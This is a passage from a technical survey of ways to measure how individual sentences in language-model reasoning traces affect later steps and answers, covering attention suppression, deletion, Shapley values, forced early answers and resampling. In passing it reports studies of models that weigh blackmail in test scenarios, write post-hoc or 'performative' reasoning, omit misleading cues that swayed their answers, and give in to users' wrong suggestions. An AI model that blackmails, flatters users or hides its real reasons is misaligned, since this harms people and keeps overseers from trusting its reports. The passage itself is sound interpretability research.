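Bogdan and colleagues leave the sentence in the text but block all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head. They run the model on the recorded trace with and without the block, and compute the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each later token. They then average the results over the tokens of each later sentence to get one score for every pair of sentences.

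Like deletion, suppression measures a direct effect, but it keeps every word in its position. Deletion moves all later text to earlier positions and can change how characters next to the gap combine into tokens, which makes it harder to match the distributions from before and after the deletion.

A head's attention weights still sum to 1 after the block. Suppose a first-layer head originally placed 0.5 on "basket" in s1, 0.3 on "basket" in x1 and 0.2 on other text. Blocking s1 raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The head now retrieves twice as much from x1, so it may get nearly the same information. In later layers, the queries and keys also change, so the weights need not rise in the same proportion.

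Bogdan and colleagues say their method assumes that a token's logits accurately capture the meaning of the sentence and that suppression does not push the model into abnormal behaviour. They check the method by comparing its scores with those from resampling, and the two correlate modestly.

Their averaging method can also affect the ranking. According to their paper, they take the logarithm of each token's divergence before averaging. Suppose one later sentence has two tokens with divergences of 1 and 0.0001, and another has 0.05 for both. The plain averages are 0.5 and 0.05, so the first sentence ranks higher. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01 and 0.05, which reverses the order. Averaging logarithms can therefore hide a large effect on a single decisive word. Wei and colleagues report that the published code leaves out the logarithm, and that the version without it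 did better in their own tests.

In one trace, the model works out how many bits the hexadecimal number 66666 has in binary. It first arrives at 20 and decides in sentence 12 to check this. It notes in sentence 43 that another calculation gives 19, asks in sentence 65 why the results differ, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. The suppression scores have local peaks for the links from 12 to 43, from 43 to 65 and from 12 to 66. These links make sense to a reader, but they come from a single trace that the team chose as a case study.

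### When the text repeats a fact

Reasoning traces often restate what the prompt says, and this can hide a strong dependence from any method that removes one sentence at a time. In the marble story, both x1 and s1 say that Sally put the marble in the basket. Suppose the log-probability of the word "basket" at the end of s3 is as follows:

| Text before the word | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
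| Everything | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| Without x1 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Without s1 | −0.15 | 0.86 |
| Without both | −2.30 | 0.10 |

Leave-one-out gives x1 and s1 a score of 0.05 each, because either can replace the other. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.20, since the text then mentions only the box. AttriCoT's equation would predict a log-probability of −0.20 with both removed, because it adds the two small effects.

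Shapley values deal with this by averaging over the orders in which one could add the sentences. If x1 comes first, it raises the log-probability from −2.30 to −0.15, a gain of 2.15. If it comes after s1, it raises the log-probability from −0.15 to −0.10, a gain of 0.05. The average is

φ(x1) = ½ (2.15 + 0.05) = 1.10

By the same calculation, s1 also gets 1.10, and the two values add to the full 2.20. For n sentences, the Shapley value averages over all n! orders, which involve 2ⁿ subsets, or more than a million for twenty sentences. *TracLLM* (2025) therefore describes sampling random orders and adding the texts one by one. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared methods for removing irrelevant passages from prompts and found leave-one-out reasonable when compute is limited, but Shapley values did better when accuracy mattered more.

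Random removal also reveals the dependence, because some runs drop x1 and s1 together. If the four cases in the table are equally common, the average log-probability is −0.125 with x1 present and −1.225 without it. A linear fit without a penalty therefore gives x1 a weight of 1.10, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods give different values when more sentences state the same fact. With three such sentences, each one matters only if the other two are missing, which happens in a quarter of random removals, but each sentence comes first in a third of random orders.

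A linear equation still cannot describe how the copies interact. In the example, it predicts about −1.8 without either sentence, when the actual value is −2.30, and about 0.4 for the full text, which is impossible because a log-probability cannot be positive. Using log-odds, as ContextCite does, avoids impossible probabilities, but the predictions would still be wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that repeated information makes the linear fit inaccurate, and advise testing the predictions on a few removals left out of the fit.

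A variant of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs of units, as many pairs as there are units, but this improved the scores only slightly. With 110 units there are 5,995 possible pairs, so 110 random pair deletions have less than a 2% chance of including a particular pair, such as x1 and s1.

Repetition also affects removal scores outside made-up examples. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a filter that masks each element of a document page and keeps the question only if the source of the answer is clear. The filter kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once, but 37% of those whose evidence had a copy. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every agent in a group has an identical clone. Leave-one-out then fails because the clone can always replace the removed agent.

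AttriCoT's scores may also show this effect. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average score was 0.21 on GSM8K, where traces are short, and 0.03 on GPQA, where they are long. Longer traces contain more restatements, which would lower the scores, but they also contain more pairs of unrelated steps, which could lower the average too.

Some researchers want repeated text to receive little credit. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes RISE, which credits a piece of text only for what the rest of the context cannot supply. Under that rule, x1 and s1 should both score low. Low scores are useful to someone who wants to shorten the text, since deleting one of the two does little harm, but they would mislead someone asking whether s3 depends on the fact that Sally used the basket. The relevant number for that question is the 2.20 for the pair.

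Shapley values are not ideal for the second question either. They split the credit equally, although s1 is probably just a copy of x1. If the story had said that Sally used a drawer, the model would presumably have written "drawer" in s1. x1 arguably deserves the whole 2.20, because it is the source of both statements. Deleting sentences from a fixed trace cannot establish this, because it doesn't show how s1 would change if x1 were different.

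### Text the model would not write

Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the sentences around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a passage that introduces John, then Charlie, and then says where "he" sometimes travels. Without the sentence about Charlie, "he" refers to John instead of Charlie.

A score can then mix two effects. Without s2, the trace goes directly from "Sally put the marble in the basket" to "So Sally still thinks it is in the basket". The latter may become less likely because the model has lost information about Anne, or because "So" and "still" no longer follow naturally. The same problem arises when an essential part of a prompt is removed. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* points out that removing the question disrupts the response whatever evidence the prompt contains, so the question can receive nearly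 all the attribution.

Suppression avoids gaps in the text, but it creates an unusual state inside the model, because during training the model could always attend to the sentences before the current word. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

Macar and colleagues studied how models respond to text they would not have written themselves. In scenarios where a model considers blackmail or whistleblowing, they inserted sentences meant to discourage the action, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern, and let the model continue freely. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's traces in other contexts. All three kinds had close to zero effect on how often the model blackmailed or blew the whistle. Sentences with the same intended meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects.

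The model did respond to the foreign sentences. In the blackmail scenario, the plan shifted in the text near 65% of the handwritten ones, compared with 67% of the sentences the model had generated. The final decision still hardly changed, which suggests that the model often returned to its original plan later. A small effect from an artificial edit is therefore weak evidence that the sentence's content is unimportant. Macar and colleagues tested insertions in a few decision-making scenarios. Deletions could instead exaggerate an effect if a later sentence is held fixed and no longer fits the damaged text.

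### Deletion, filler, paraphrase and mistakes

Researchers can also replace a step instead of deleting it. Each kind of edit tests something different, as these versions of s2 show:

| Edit | What the model reads in place of s2 | What a drop in the probability of s3 may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | s3 used information that the other text lacks, or no longer follows smoothly |
| Filler | A row of dots | The same, but without closing the gap |
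| Paraphrase | "Anne put it in the box while Sally was out." | s3 depends on the exact wording |
| Mistake | "Anne moved it to the box while Sally watched." | s3 depends on Sally's absence, or the model noticed a contradiction |

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes typical ways to make such edits to a whole trace. Its filler replaces every character with three dots, and a helper model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes the paraphrases and mistakes. Applied to s1 alone, this filler would turn 35 characters into 105 dots. A row of dots like this is at least as unusual as a missing sentence, so the filler is neutral only in content. The paraphrases and mistakes read more naturally, but they are still another model's text.

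The choice of edit can change a study's results. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which examines how strongly models rely on their reasoning in languages with more or less training data, reports two main estimates for each edit. When the model had to answer before finishing its reasoning, the estimates were 0.015 and 0.024. When filler replaced the reasoning, they were −0.014 and 0.021. The second estimate barely changed, but the first switched sign, and the gap between them grew from 0.009 to 0.034. All these values are small, so the change of sign alone deserves little weight, but a researcher who used only one edit would have reported a rather different gap depending on which one they chose.

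Paraphrases are most useful as a control. If a paraphrase of s2 lowers the log-probability of s3 by 0.1 and a version of similar length with a factual mistake lowers it by 0.8, most of the 0.8 drop comes from the changed fact rather than the unfamiliar wording. Deletion has no such control, because no other edit removes the same amount of text while preserving the meaning of s2.

Inserting a mistake comes closest to testing whether a later step uses a particular fact, but models can react to the mistake in several ways. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses the example of someone who has five apples and buys three more. The edited step changes the three to seven, for a total of 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, point out the error and correct it, or continue with 12.

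Leave-one-out and related scores cannot distinguish all three reactions, because they only measure the probability of the recorded sentence. Suppose that sentence gives the total as 8. It stays likely if the model ignores the mistake in the edited step. It becomes unlikely if the model goes back to the problem statement and writes "Wait", or if it uses the edited step and writes 12. The score may be the same in these last two cases, and they can only be distinguished by generating a new continuation from the edited step.

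## Stopping the reasoning early

Early answering removes everything after a chosen sentence instead of editing a sentence in the middle of the trace. A researcher cuts the trace, makes the model answer at once, and repeats this for every sentence. In the marble story, the first cut comes before s1, when the model has read only the prompt, and the last comes after s3. At each cut, the researcher adds the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening words of an answer, such as "Sally will look in the". Plotting the probability of "basket" against the position of the cut shows how the answer develops.

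The opening words keep the model from continuing to reason. When *OS-Pruner* (2026) cut traces very early without forcing an answer, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept reasoning in the answer section.

Forced-answer importance is the change in the answer distribution from one cut to the next. Bogdan and colleagues force 100 answers at each cut and compute the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the sentence. With made-up probabilities, the marble trace might look like this:

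| Cut | "basket" | "box" | Importance of the sentence just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before s1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| After s1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| After s2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After s3 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

Here s2 makes "basket" less likely, perhaps because "box" is now the last container in the text, and s3 reverses this. The divergence has no sign, so both sentences score highly. The three scores add up to 1.00, but the divergence between the first cut and the last is only 0.14. Much of s3's score comes from undoing the effect of s2.

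The score measures a sentence's direct effect on an answer given immediately after it. It also depends on the order of the text. If a trace states a fact twice, the first statement usually gets the credit, because the second adds nothing new. Unlike Shapley values, forced-answer importance uses only the order in which the model wrote the sentences.

### The first early-answering experiments

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made the method widely known in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They wanted to detect post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its conclusion is already certain. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and cut its traces after every sentence. For each cut, they measured how often the model gave the same answer as after the full trace.

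They summarised each task by the area over this curve, which is 0 if the model gives its final answer at every cut. The area was 0.02 for easy school science questions and 0.44 for algebra problems (AQuA), where the full trace changed the model's initial answer more than 60% of the time. A second test, which inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, ranked the tasks in almost the same order.

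The area had little to do with whether reasoning helped. On the logic questions in LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the area was the second largest, at 0.26. The reasoning presumably changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Lanham and colleagues pointed out that post-hoc reasoning can still faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

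Their traces averaged only four sentences. Current reasoning models write hundreds, so researchers now ask where in a long trace the answer settles.

### Three definitions of a settled answer

Studies define this point differently. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first cut that produces the correct answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, choose the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, use the last change in the forced answer.

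The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose a trace has ten sentences and the correct answer is A:

| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | B | A | B | A | A | B | A | A |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The first correct answer comes after sentence 2, the largest rise after sentence 4 and the last change after sentence 7. So 80%, 60% or 30% of the sentences were written after the answer settled, depending on which of these points is used.

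Datta and colleagues tested several Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B on four kinds of task. For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks. The forced answer changed in about 2% of traces when the model had to choose a software tool, but in about 81% when it solved mathematics problems with numeric answers. "Decide early" therefore describes the tool choices better than the numeric answers.

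The forced answer on numeric problems changed 7.2 times per trace on average, but many of the changes were brief. After Datta and colleagues filtered out answers that did not persist for several sentences, 1.6 changes remained, and the text after the last change grew from 847 to 1,193 tokens. They also found that on harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics from 2026, 32% to 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change.

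Scalena and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Confidence usually jumped at one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens in Gemma's traces and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b's, depending on the dataset.

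These percentages are not comparable with those of Datta and colleagues, who include answers that never changed. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces where the model could not answer the question correctly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

A forced answer can also miss information already present in the text or the model. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model read the end of the cut trace and gave its own answer. It was more accurate than the original model's forced answers, by 8.4 percentage points after 500 tokens of reasoning and 3.2 points after 2,000. Some of this advantage may come from the second model's own knowledge. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's activations. In smaller distilled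 versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes improved during the trace while the forced answers did not. The researchers suspect this is because the forcing prompt is unlike anything the model would write itself.

### The reasoning horizon

Cutting can also be combined with an inserted mistake. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, delete all later steps and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls:

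score = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|

The margin M is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any wrong answer. If the margin falls from 8 to 2, the score is 75. A negative score means that the mistake increased the margin.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logical deduction and school arithmetic, with 100 examples per task. They call the step with the highest average score the reasoning horizon, and report that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. They conclude that later steps have little effect on the answer or even harm it.

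The detailed results are less uniform. The horizon was at step 5 or 6 of 8 in arithmetic, between steps 9 and 11 of 12 in bracket matching, and between steps 11 and 16 of 16 in deduction, which is 63% to 100% of the way through the reasoning. For two of the three models, the peak in deduction was the last step, so there were no steps after the horizon to ignore.

The design also makes a low score hard to interpret, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge. When they corrupt a late step, the earlier steps are still correct and may be enough to produce the answer, so the late step could score near zero even if it influenced the model in the original trace. The experiment is better evidence that mistakes can have very different effects in different models. On the deduction task, two models had positive average scores, but Gemma 2 9B scored −52.5 while answering 99% of the questions correctly.

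### What models write after the answer settles

The forced answer can stay the same for the second half of a trace, producing a flat curve, whether the model is checking its result, justifying an answer it already has, or filling space because training rewarded long responses.

Checking is especially easy to mistake for filler because text after the last answer change, by definition, did not change the answer. Suppose a check finds an error in one trace out of 50. In the other 49, the curve stays flat through the check, so the check counts as text written after the answer had settled. In the trace where it finds the error, the check causes the last answer change and so isn't counted as late text.

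Real checks rarely find errors. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models and located every point where a trace states a possible answer. Over 90% of the passages between one stated answer and the next confirmed the earlier answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first stated answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, a small gain for so much text but evidence that some of it is useful.

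To test whether the later text has any effect, Scalena and colleagues changed some of its numbers, using gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed half, it kept its answer in 72%. They also tried deleting everything after the boundary and changing numbers before it. The model then kept its answer in 61% of runs with 20% of those numbers changed, and in 27% with half changed.

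The comparison favours the later text, because in that condition the model could still read an intact derivation of the answer. Even so, the answer changed in 28% of the runs where half the later numbers were wrong. The later text could therefore mislead the model even though the model could reach its answer without it. Scalena and colleagues also caution that late steps may have uses that a forced answer does not measure, such as helping with follow-up questions.

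In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) separate two ways a step can matter. They change the numbers in a step and force an answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers changed too. The first effect shows whether the model needs the step, and the second shows whether the step alone can lead the model to its original answer. The overall score is the average size of the two effects. A check that repeats a finished calculation might have effects of 0 and 0.6, for a score of 0.3, while its forced-answer importance would be close to zero.

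Some checks passed this test and others failed. In one example the model followed a correct check and recovered from the damaged steps, and in another it ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. On the MATH dataset, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Later steps scored higher on average than earlier ones. This suggests that late text is not useless, though late steps are also more likely to state the answer, and the model may simply copy it.

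Question difficulty affects how much of a trace is justification or filler. Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with the predictions of another language model that read only the text of the trace. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers matched its final answers long before the other model could predict them. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the forced answers and the predictions came to match the final answers at a similar pace. They call the first pattern performative reasoning, because the text reads as if DeepSeek-R1 were still undecided.

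When a probe was at least 90% confident throughout a trace, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of its steps on MMLU, compared with 4.5% in other traces. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such steps usually reflect real uncertainty, but the difference is only about twofold, so many do not.

A flat curve also doesn't mean that the trace misstates the model's reasons. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) added misleading cues to prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. Some QwQ-32B traces stated that the cue had decided the answer, even though they had little influence on the model's confidence in that answer, which was high from start to finish. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, confidence often rose during traces that never acknowledged the cue, so these traces influenced the answer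 but left out a reason for it.

### Plans, calculations and the missing continuation

The main flaw of forced answering is that it gives a sentence no credit for the text it leads to. The probability of an answer after the first i steps is a sum over everything the model might write next:

P(answer | s1 … si) = Σ P(continuation | s1 … si) · P(answer | s1 … si, continuation)

Forcing an answer replaces this sum with the single case in which the continuation is empty. A plan affects the answer mainly through the first factor, by making certain continuations more likely, so the measurement leaves out most of its influence.

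In the trace about the hexadecimal number 66666, a model forced to answer right after deciding to check would probably still answer 20 bits, because it has not yet done the calculation that gives 19. Stopping early would then attribute the whole change to the calculation, although the model might never have done it without deciding to check.

This fits the results of *Thought Anchors*, where Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences performing active computation had the highest forced-answer importance of the common sentence types. They note that earlier sentences may already have determined those computations. When importance is instead measured by letting the model continue freely (counterfactual importance), plans and expressions of doubt rank highest.

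In the Apple study *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also let the model continue. They sampled 128 continuations at each cut and measured the share that ended in the correct answer, which they call the potential. The potential estimates the full sum above, so it can rise as soon as the model writes a good plan.

The potential, by contrast, does not rise at a step that the model would reliably take anyway. If a model always carries out a long multiplication when it reaches a certain point, nearly all continuations from there already include it, though Bachmann and colleagues point out that such a step may still be necessary. A forced answer would change sharply at the same step, because the result is now in the text. Comparing the two curves can therefore distinguish a decision that changes the model's course from routine work that it would have done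 anyway.

They applied the method to six Qwen and Llama models on the 2024 AIME, keeping only responses with correct answers. Sharp rises appeared in 36% to 62% of these traces, depending on the model, and sharp falls in 5% to 41%. Only 15% to 45% of the curves rose steadily. Some rises came from steps that look like insights, such as noticing a symmetry, but others from steps that seem trivial.

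Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct traces never falls from one token to the next. Selecting only the correct traces is enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that each step helps. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next sentence is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The average over all traces stays at 0.5. Of 100 traces, 40 succeed after the rise and 10 after the fall, so the average among the successful ones is 0.68.

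A late rise can also come from a lucky guess. In up to 20% of the correct traces, depending on the model, the potential stayed near zero until almost the end. Bachmann and colleagues found that these traces nearly always ended in a guess that did not rely on the earlier reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues saw forced-answer confidence jump near the end of traces from distilled models and took this as a sign that the models needed the whole trace, but a guess in the last sentence would produce the same jump.

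### If the model says "basket" from the start

Suppose the forced answer to the marble question is "basket" with a probability of 0.95 before s1, and the probability stays at 0.95 after each step. The model can then give that answer from the prompt alone, without writing s1, s2 or s3, so all three steps have a forced-answer importance near zero. If "basket" is correct, Scalena and colleagues would have excluded the trace from their analysis.

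The curve does not show how the model got the answer from the prompt. The model may have kept track of Sally's absence in its internal vectors while reading the story, or it may always name the first container. Either would produce the same flat line. The curve measures only the answer, so the steps could still depend closely on the story and on each other. For example, the model might write "while Sally was away" only because she leaves in x2.

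A settled answer can also change again, for instance if s2 wrongly said that Sally watched the move.

The opposite result would be just as easy to misread. If the forced answer stayed "box" until s3, s3 would get nearly all the credit for "basket", even if the model wrote s3 only because s2 had mentioned that Sally was away.

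## Resampling a sentence and what follows it

Forcing the model to answer misses any effect a sentence has through the text it leads to. Resampling captures this effect by letting the model continue from a chosen point until it reaches its own answer. A researcher does this many times with the sentence in place and many times without it, then compares the answers to measure the sentence's total effect.

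Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, first did something similar with single tokens. They took one response from GPT-3.5 and, at each token, listed up to ten tokens that the model had at least a 5% chance of writing there. For each listed token, they sampled 30 continuations and recorded the final answers. In one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was most likely until the 34th token, when the model named the actress Mia Sara instead. After that, nearly all the probability was on the wrong name. Some turning points looked trivial, as in a school mathematics problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

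### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues apply the same idea to whole sentences. They call their measure counterfactual importance, and compute it for a sentence S_i in three steps:

1. Sample 100 rollouts from just after S_i and record their final answers, A.
2. Sample 100 rollouts from just before S_i. The model writes a new sentence T_i in its place and continues to a final answer, A′.
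3. Keep only the rollouts from step 2 in which T_i differs in meaning from S_i, and compute the KL divergence between their answers and those from step 1.

importance(S_i) = D[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

The symbol ≉ means "not similar to". A small embedding model turns each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and two sentences count as different if the cosine similarity of their vectors is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity between original sentences and their replacements in this dataset, so about half of all replacements count as different.

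The filter can change the result a lot. Suppose 90% of rollouts that include s2 in the marble story ("Anne moved it to the box while Sally was away") end in "basket". Of 100 rollouts from just before s2, 50 begin with a paraphrase of it, and 90% of those also end in "basket". The other 50 begin with something else, and 60% of them end in "basket". Without the filter, all 100 rollouts count, so 75% end in "basket" and the divergence between 75% and 90% is 0.09. The filter removes the paraphrases, which lowers the 75% to 60% and raises the divergence to 0.31.

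Among the common sentence types, plans and expressions of doubt had the highest average importance, above fact retrieval and calculation. The smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Position may explain part of this pattern, since a sentence can change the answer less once the answer is nearly fixed. Self-checks, which mostly come in the second half of a trace, scored lower, and sentences that state the final answer scored lowest.

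The ranking also depends on the task. When JeaniceK and colleagues resampled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's reasoning about 18 ambiguous court cases, the most important sentences were mostly ones that retrieved facts. They suspect that a verdict requires combining many facts, while mathematics requires more planning. The marble story is probably more like the court cases.

### How many bits are in 66666?

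The trace about the number of binary digits, or bits, in the base-16 number 66666 best illustrates what resampling can find. The correct answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count.

The model reaches an answer of 20 in sentence 11. In sentence 12 it decides to check, and mentions that a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13 it proposes another approach, converting the number to decimal and finding how many bits that value needs. The conversion gives 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), so the model arrives at 19 bits in sentence 41.

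The share of rollouts with the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, which has the highest importance in the trace. Forced answers do not reveal the role of sentence 13. Sentence 12 names the real reason for the discrepancy, but accuracy was still falling when the model wrote it. Sentence 41, where the model first works out the number 19, only completes the plan from sentence 13.

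Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. The two that led to the correct answer both proposed a conversion, one to decimal and the other step by step. The other three led to a wrong answer, including one that wrote the first digit as 0110, with the leading zero visible. The high score therefore reflects a choice between approaches, only some of which tend to expose the mistake.

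### From one sentence to a later one

The same rollouts can also show how a sentence affects later steps. The score is a difference between two probabilities:

importance(S_i → S_j) = P(S_j appears | S_i kept) − P(S_j appears | S_i replaced by a different sentence)

A sentence s_j counts as appearing in a rollout if at least one sentence there has a cosine similarity to it of 0.8 or more. In the marble story, if s3 appears in 80 of 100 rollouts with s2 and in 20 of 50 without it, the score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Unlike KL divergence, the score has a sign, which shows whether a sentence makes a later one more or less likely. This version of resampling scores pairs of sentences, which answers Wei and colleagues' objection that resampling gives no scores between pairs of units.

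In one trace, the model counts how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised by 0.39 the probability that the model would next say it was starting with the 4s. When the model remarked that its result seemed "quite a large difference", the probability that it would go through each step again rose by 0.32. An earlier calculation about the 8s lowered the probability of this recheck by 0.16.

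These scores depend on finding a match anywhere in the rest of the rollout, so a replacement that leads to longer reasoning creates more chances for a match. This matters most for stock phrases such as "Let me check that again", which a model may write for many reasons.

### Sampling noise

A probability estimated from 100 rollouts is only approximate. Suppose the true probability of the correct answer is 0.5 both with and without a sentence, and the filter leaves 50 of the 100 replacements. The standard error of the difference is then

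√(0.25/50 + 0.25/100) ≈ 0.09

Differences of up to 0.17 in either direction are therefore compatible with no effect. In a trace of 144 sentences, about seven would exceed that limit by chance even if no sentence had an effect. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts.

Neighbouring sentences also share data, because the rollouts from just after s2 are the same as those from just before s3. If too many of them happen to end in "basket", s2 will seem to help and s3 will seem to hurt. A peak followed immediately by a dip can therefore come from chance variation in a single batch of rollouts.

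KL divergence has a further problem, which is that it cannot be negative, so noise pushes its average above zero. For k possible answers, n retained replacements and m comparison rollouts, a sentence with no effect has an expected score of roughly

(k − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With two answers, 50 replacements and 100 comparison rollouts, this is 0.015. With only 10 replacements it is 0.055, and with five possible answers as well it would be 0.22. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 replacements remain. Calculations have this problem more often than plans or doubts, because the model tends to write the same calculation again. Noise should therefore inflate the scores of calculations more, so it is unlikely to explain why plans rank higher.

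Some later studies use far fewer rollouts. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń, 2026) looks for the sentences that commit a model to agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. They sampled 20 rollouts at each sentence boundary, did not filter the replacements by meaning, and counted a sentence as an anchor if accuracy changed by at least 0.5. At an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error of this change is 0.16, so the threshold excludes most of the noise.

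Their totals are still puzzling. On one model, they found 1,462 sentences that committed it to the user's wrong answer. By their definition, such sentences come only from traces where the model gave in. There were 101 of these traces, so they averaged more than 14 such sentences each. Accuracy cannot fall by half 14 times without recovering in between, so the model's leaning must have swung back and forth. That fits poorly with the idea that one sentence commits the model to an answer.

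### Cost

A rollout from the start of a trace has to generate about as much text as the whole trace, and a rollout from near the end has to generate very little. If the average is half the length, a trace of 144 sentences and 4,200 tokens needs

144 × 100 × 2,100 ≈ 30 million tokens

Resampling the 20 traces in *Thought Anchors* would take about 600 million tokens. Leave-one-out removal would take 145 forward passes over one such trace, or about 0.6 million tokens, and the model could process the tokens in each pass in parallel instead of generating them one at a time. Bigelow and colleagues needed about 1 million tokens for each of GPT-3.5's shorter responses, which cost about $2 per response, and limited themselves to 30 examples per task.

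Resampling takes so much compute that it is better suited to studying a few traces in depth than to monitoring a model in use, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest concentrating rollouts on the most informative positions. For example, a researcher could sample 10 rollouts at every tenth sentence and add more only where the answers shift, although this could miss a sentence whose effect the next few sentences reverse.

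### What counts as a different sentence

The threshold of 0.8 is a median, so it changes with the data. If a model's replacements were nearly all close paraphrases, the median might be 0.95, and half of those paraphrases would still count as different in meaning. Scores from two models or two tasks may therefore be based on different thresholds.

Embeddings can also miss the most important differences in meaning. "Anne moved it to the box while Sally watched" shares nearly all its words with s2, and an embedding model may well place the two close together. The filter would then discard this replacement, which reverses the meaning of s2, and keep harmless ones such as "Let me think about what Sally knows." It could also discard a calculation that differs from the original in one digit.

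The replacements usually differ from the original in several ways. If the model writes "So the marble is now in the box" instead of s2, the new sentence doesn't mention Anne or say that Sally is absent, and it draws a conclusion about the marble. Any of these differences could change the answer. The score compares s2 with the mixture of sentences the model would otherwise have written, so it can change when that mixture changes, even if s2 and its role stay the same.

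*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* uses a more controlled contrast. It replaces a step with an incompatible one, lets the model continue, and scores how consistently this makes a correct answer wrong. On ten questions, the average score was 0.41 for the original traces and 0.88 after low-scoring steps were pruned. Pruning those steps would raise the average in any case, so the 0.41 is more informative, and it suggests that models could do without many of their steps. However, the model would often be very unlikely to write the incompatible sentence itself, in which case the researcher has to choose the contrast.

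### Sentences that the model writes again

A step can also be necessary and still have a counterfactual importance near zero. If the model replaces s2 with "Let me think about what Sally knows", it may well state in the next sentence that Anne moved the marble while Sally was away. The rollout then ends in "basket" as before, so s2 looks unimportant even though the model needs its content.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues measure how hard it is to remove a sentence's content from the reasoning. They resample from the sentence's position and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they resample from its position, and they repeat this until the content no longer returns or they reach a set limit. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds its content survives. A sentence with low importance but high resilience may state something essential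 that the model always produces again after it is removed. If both are low, the sentence is probably dispensable.

They also define a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, which uses only rollouts where nothing similar to the sentence appears at any later point:

importance++(S_i) = D[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

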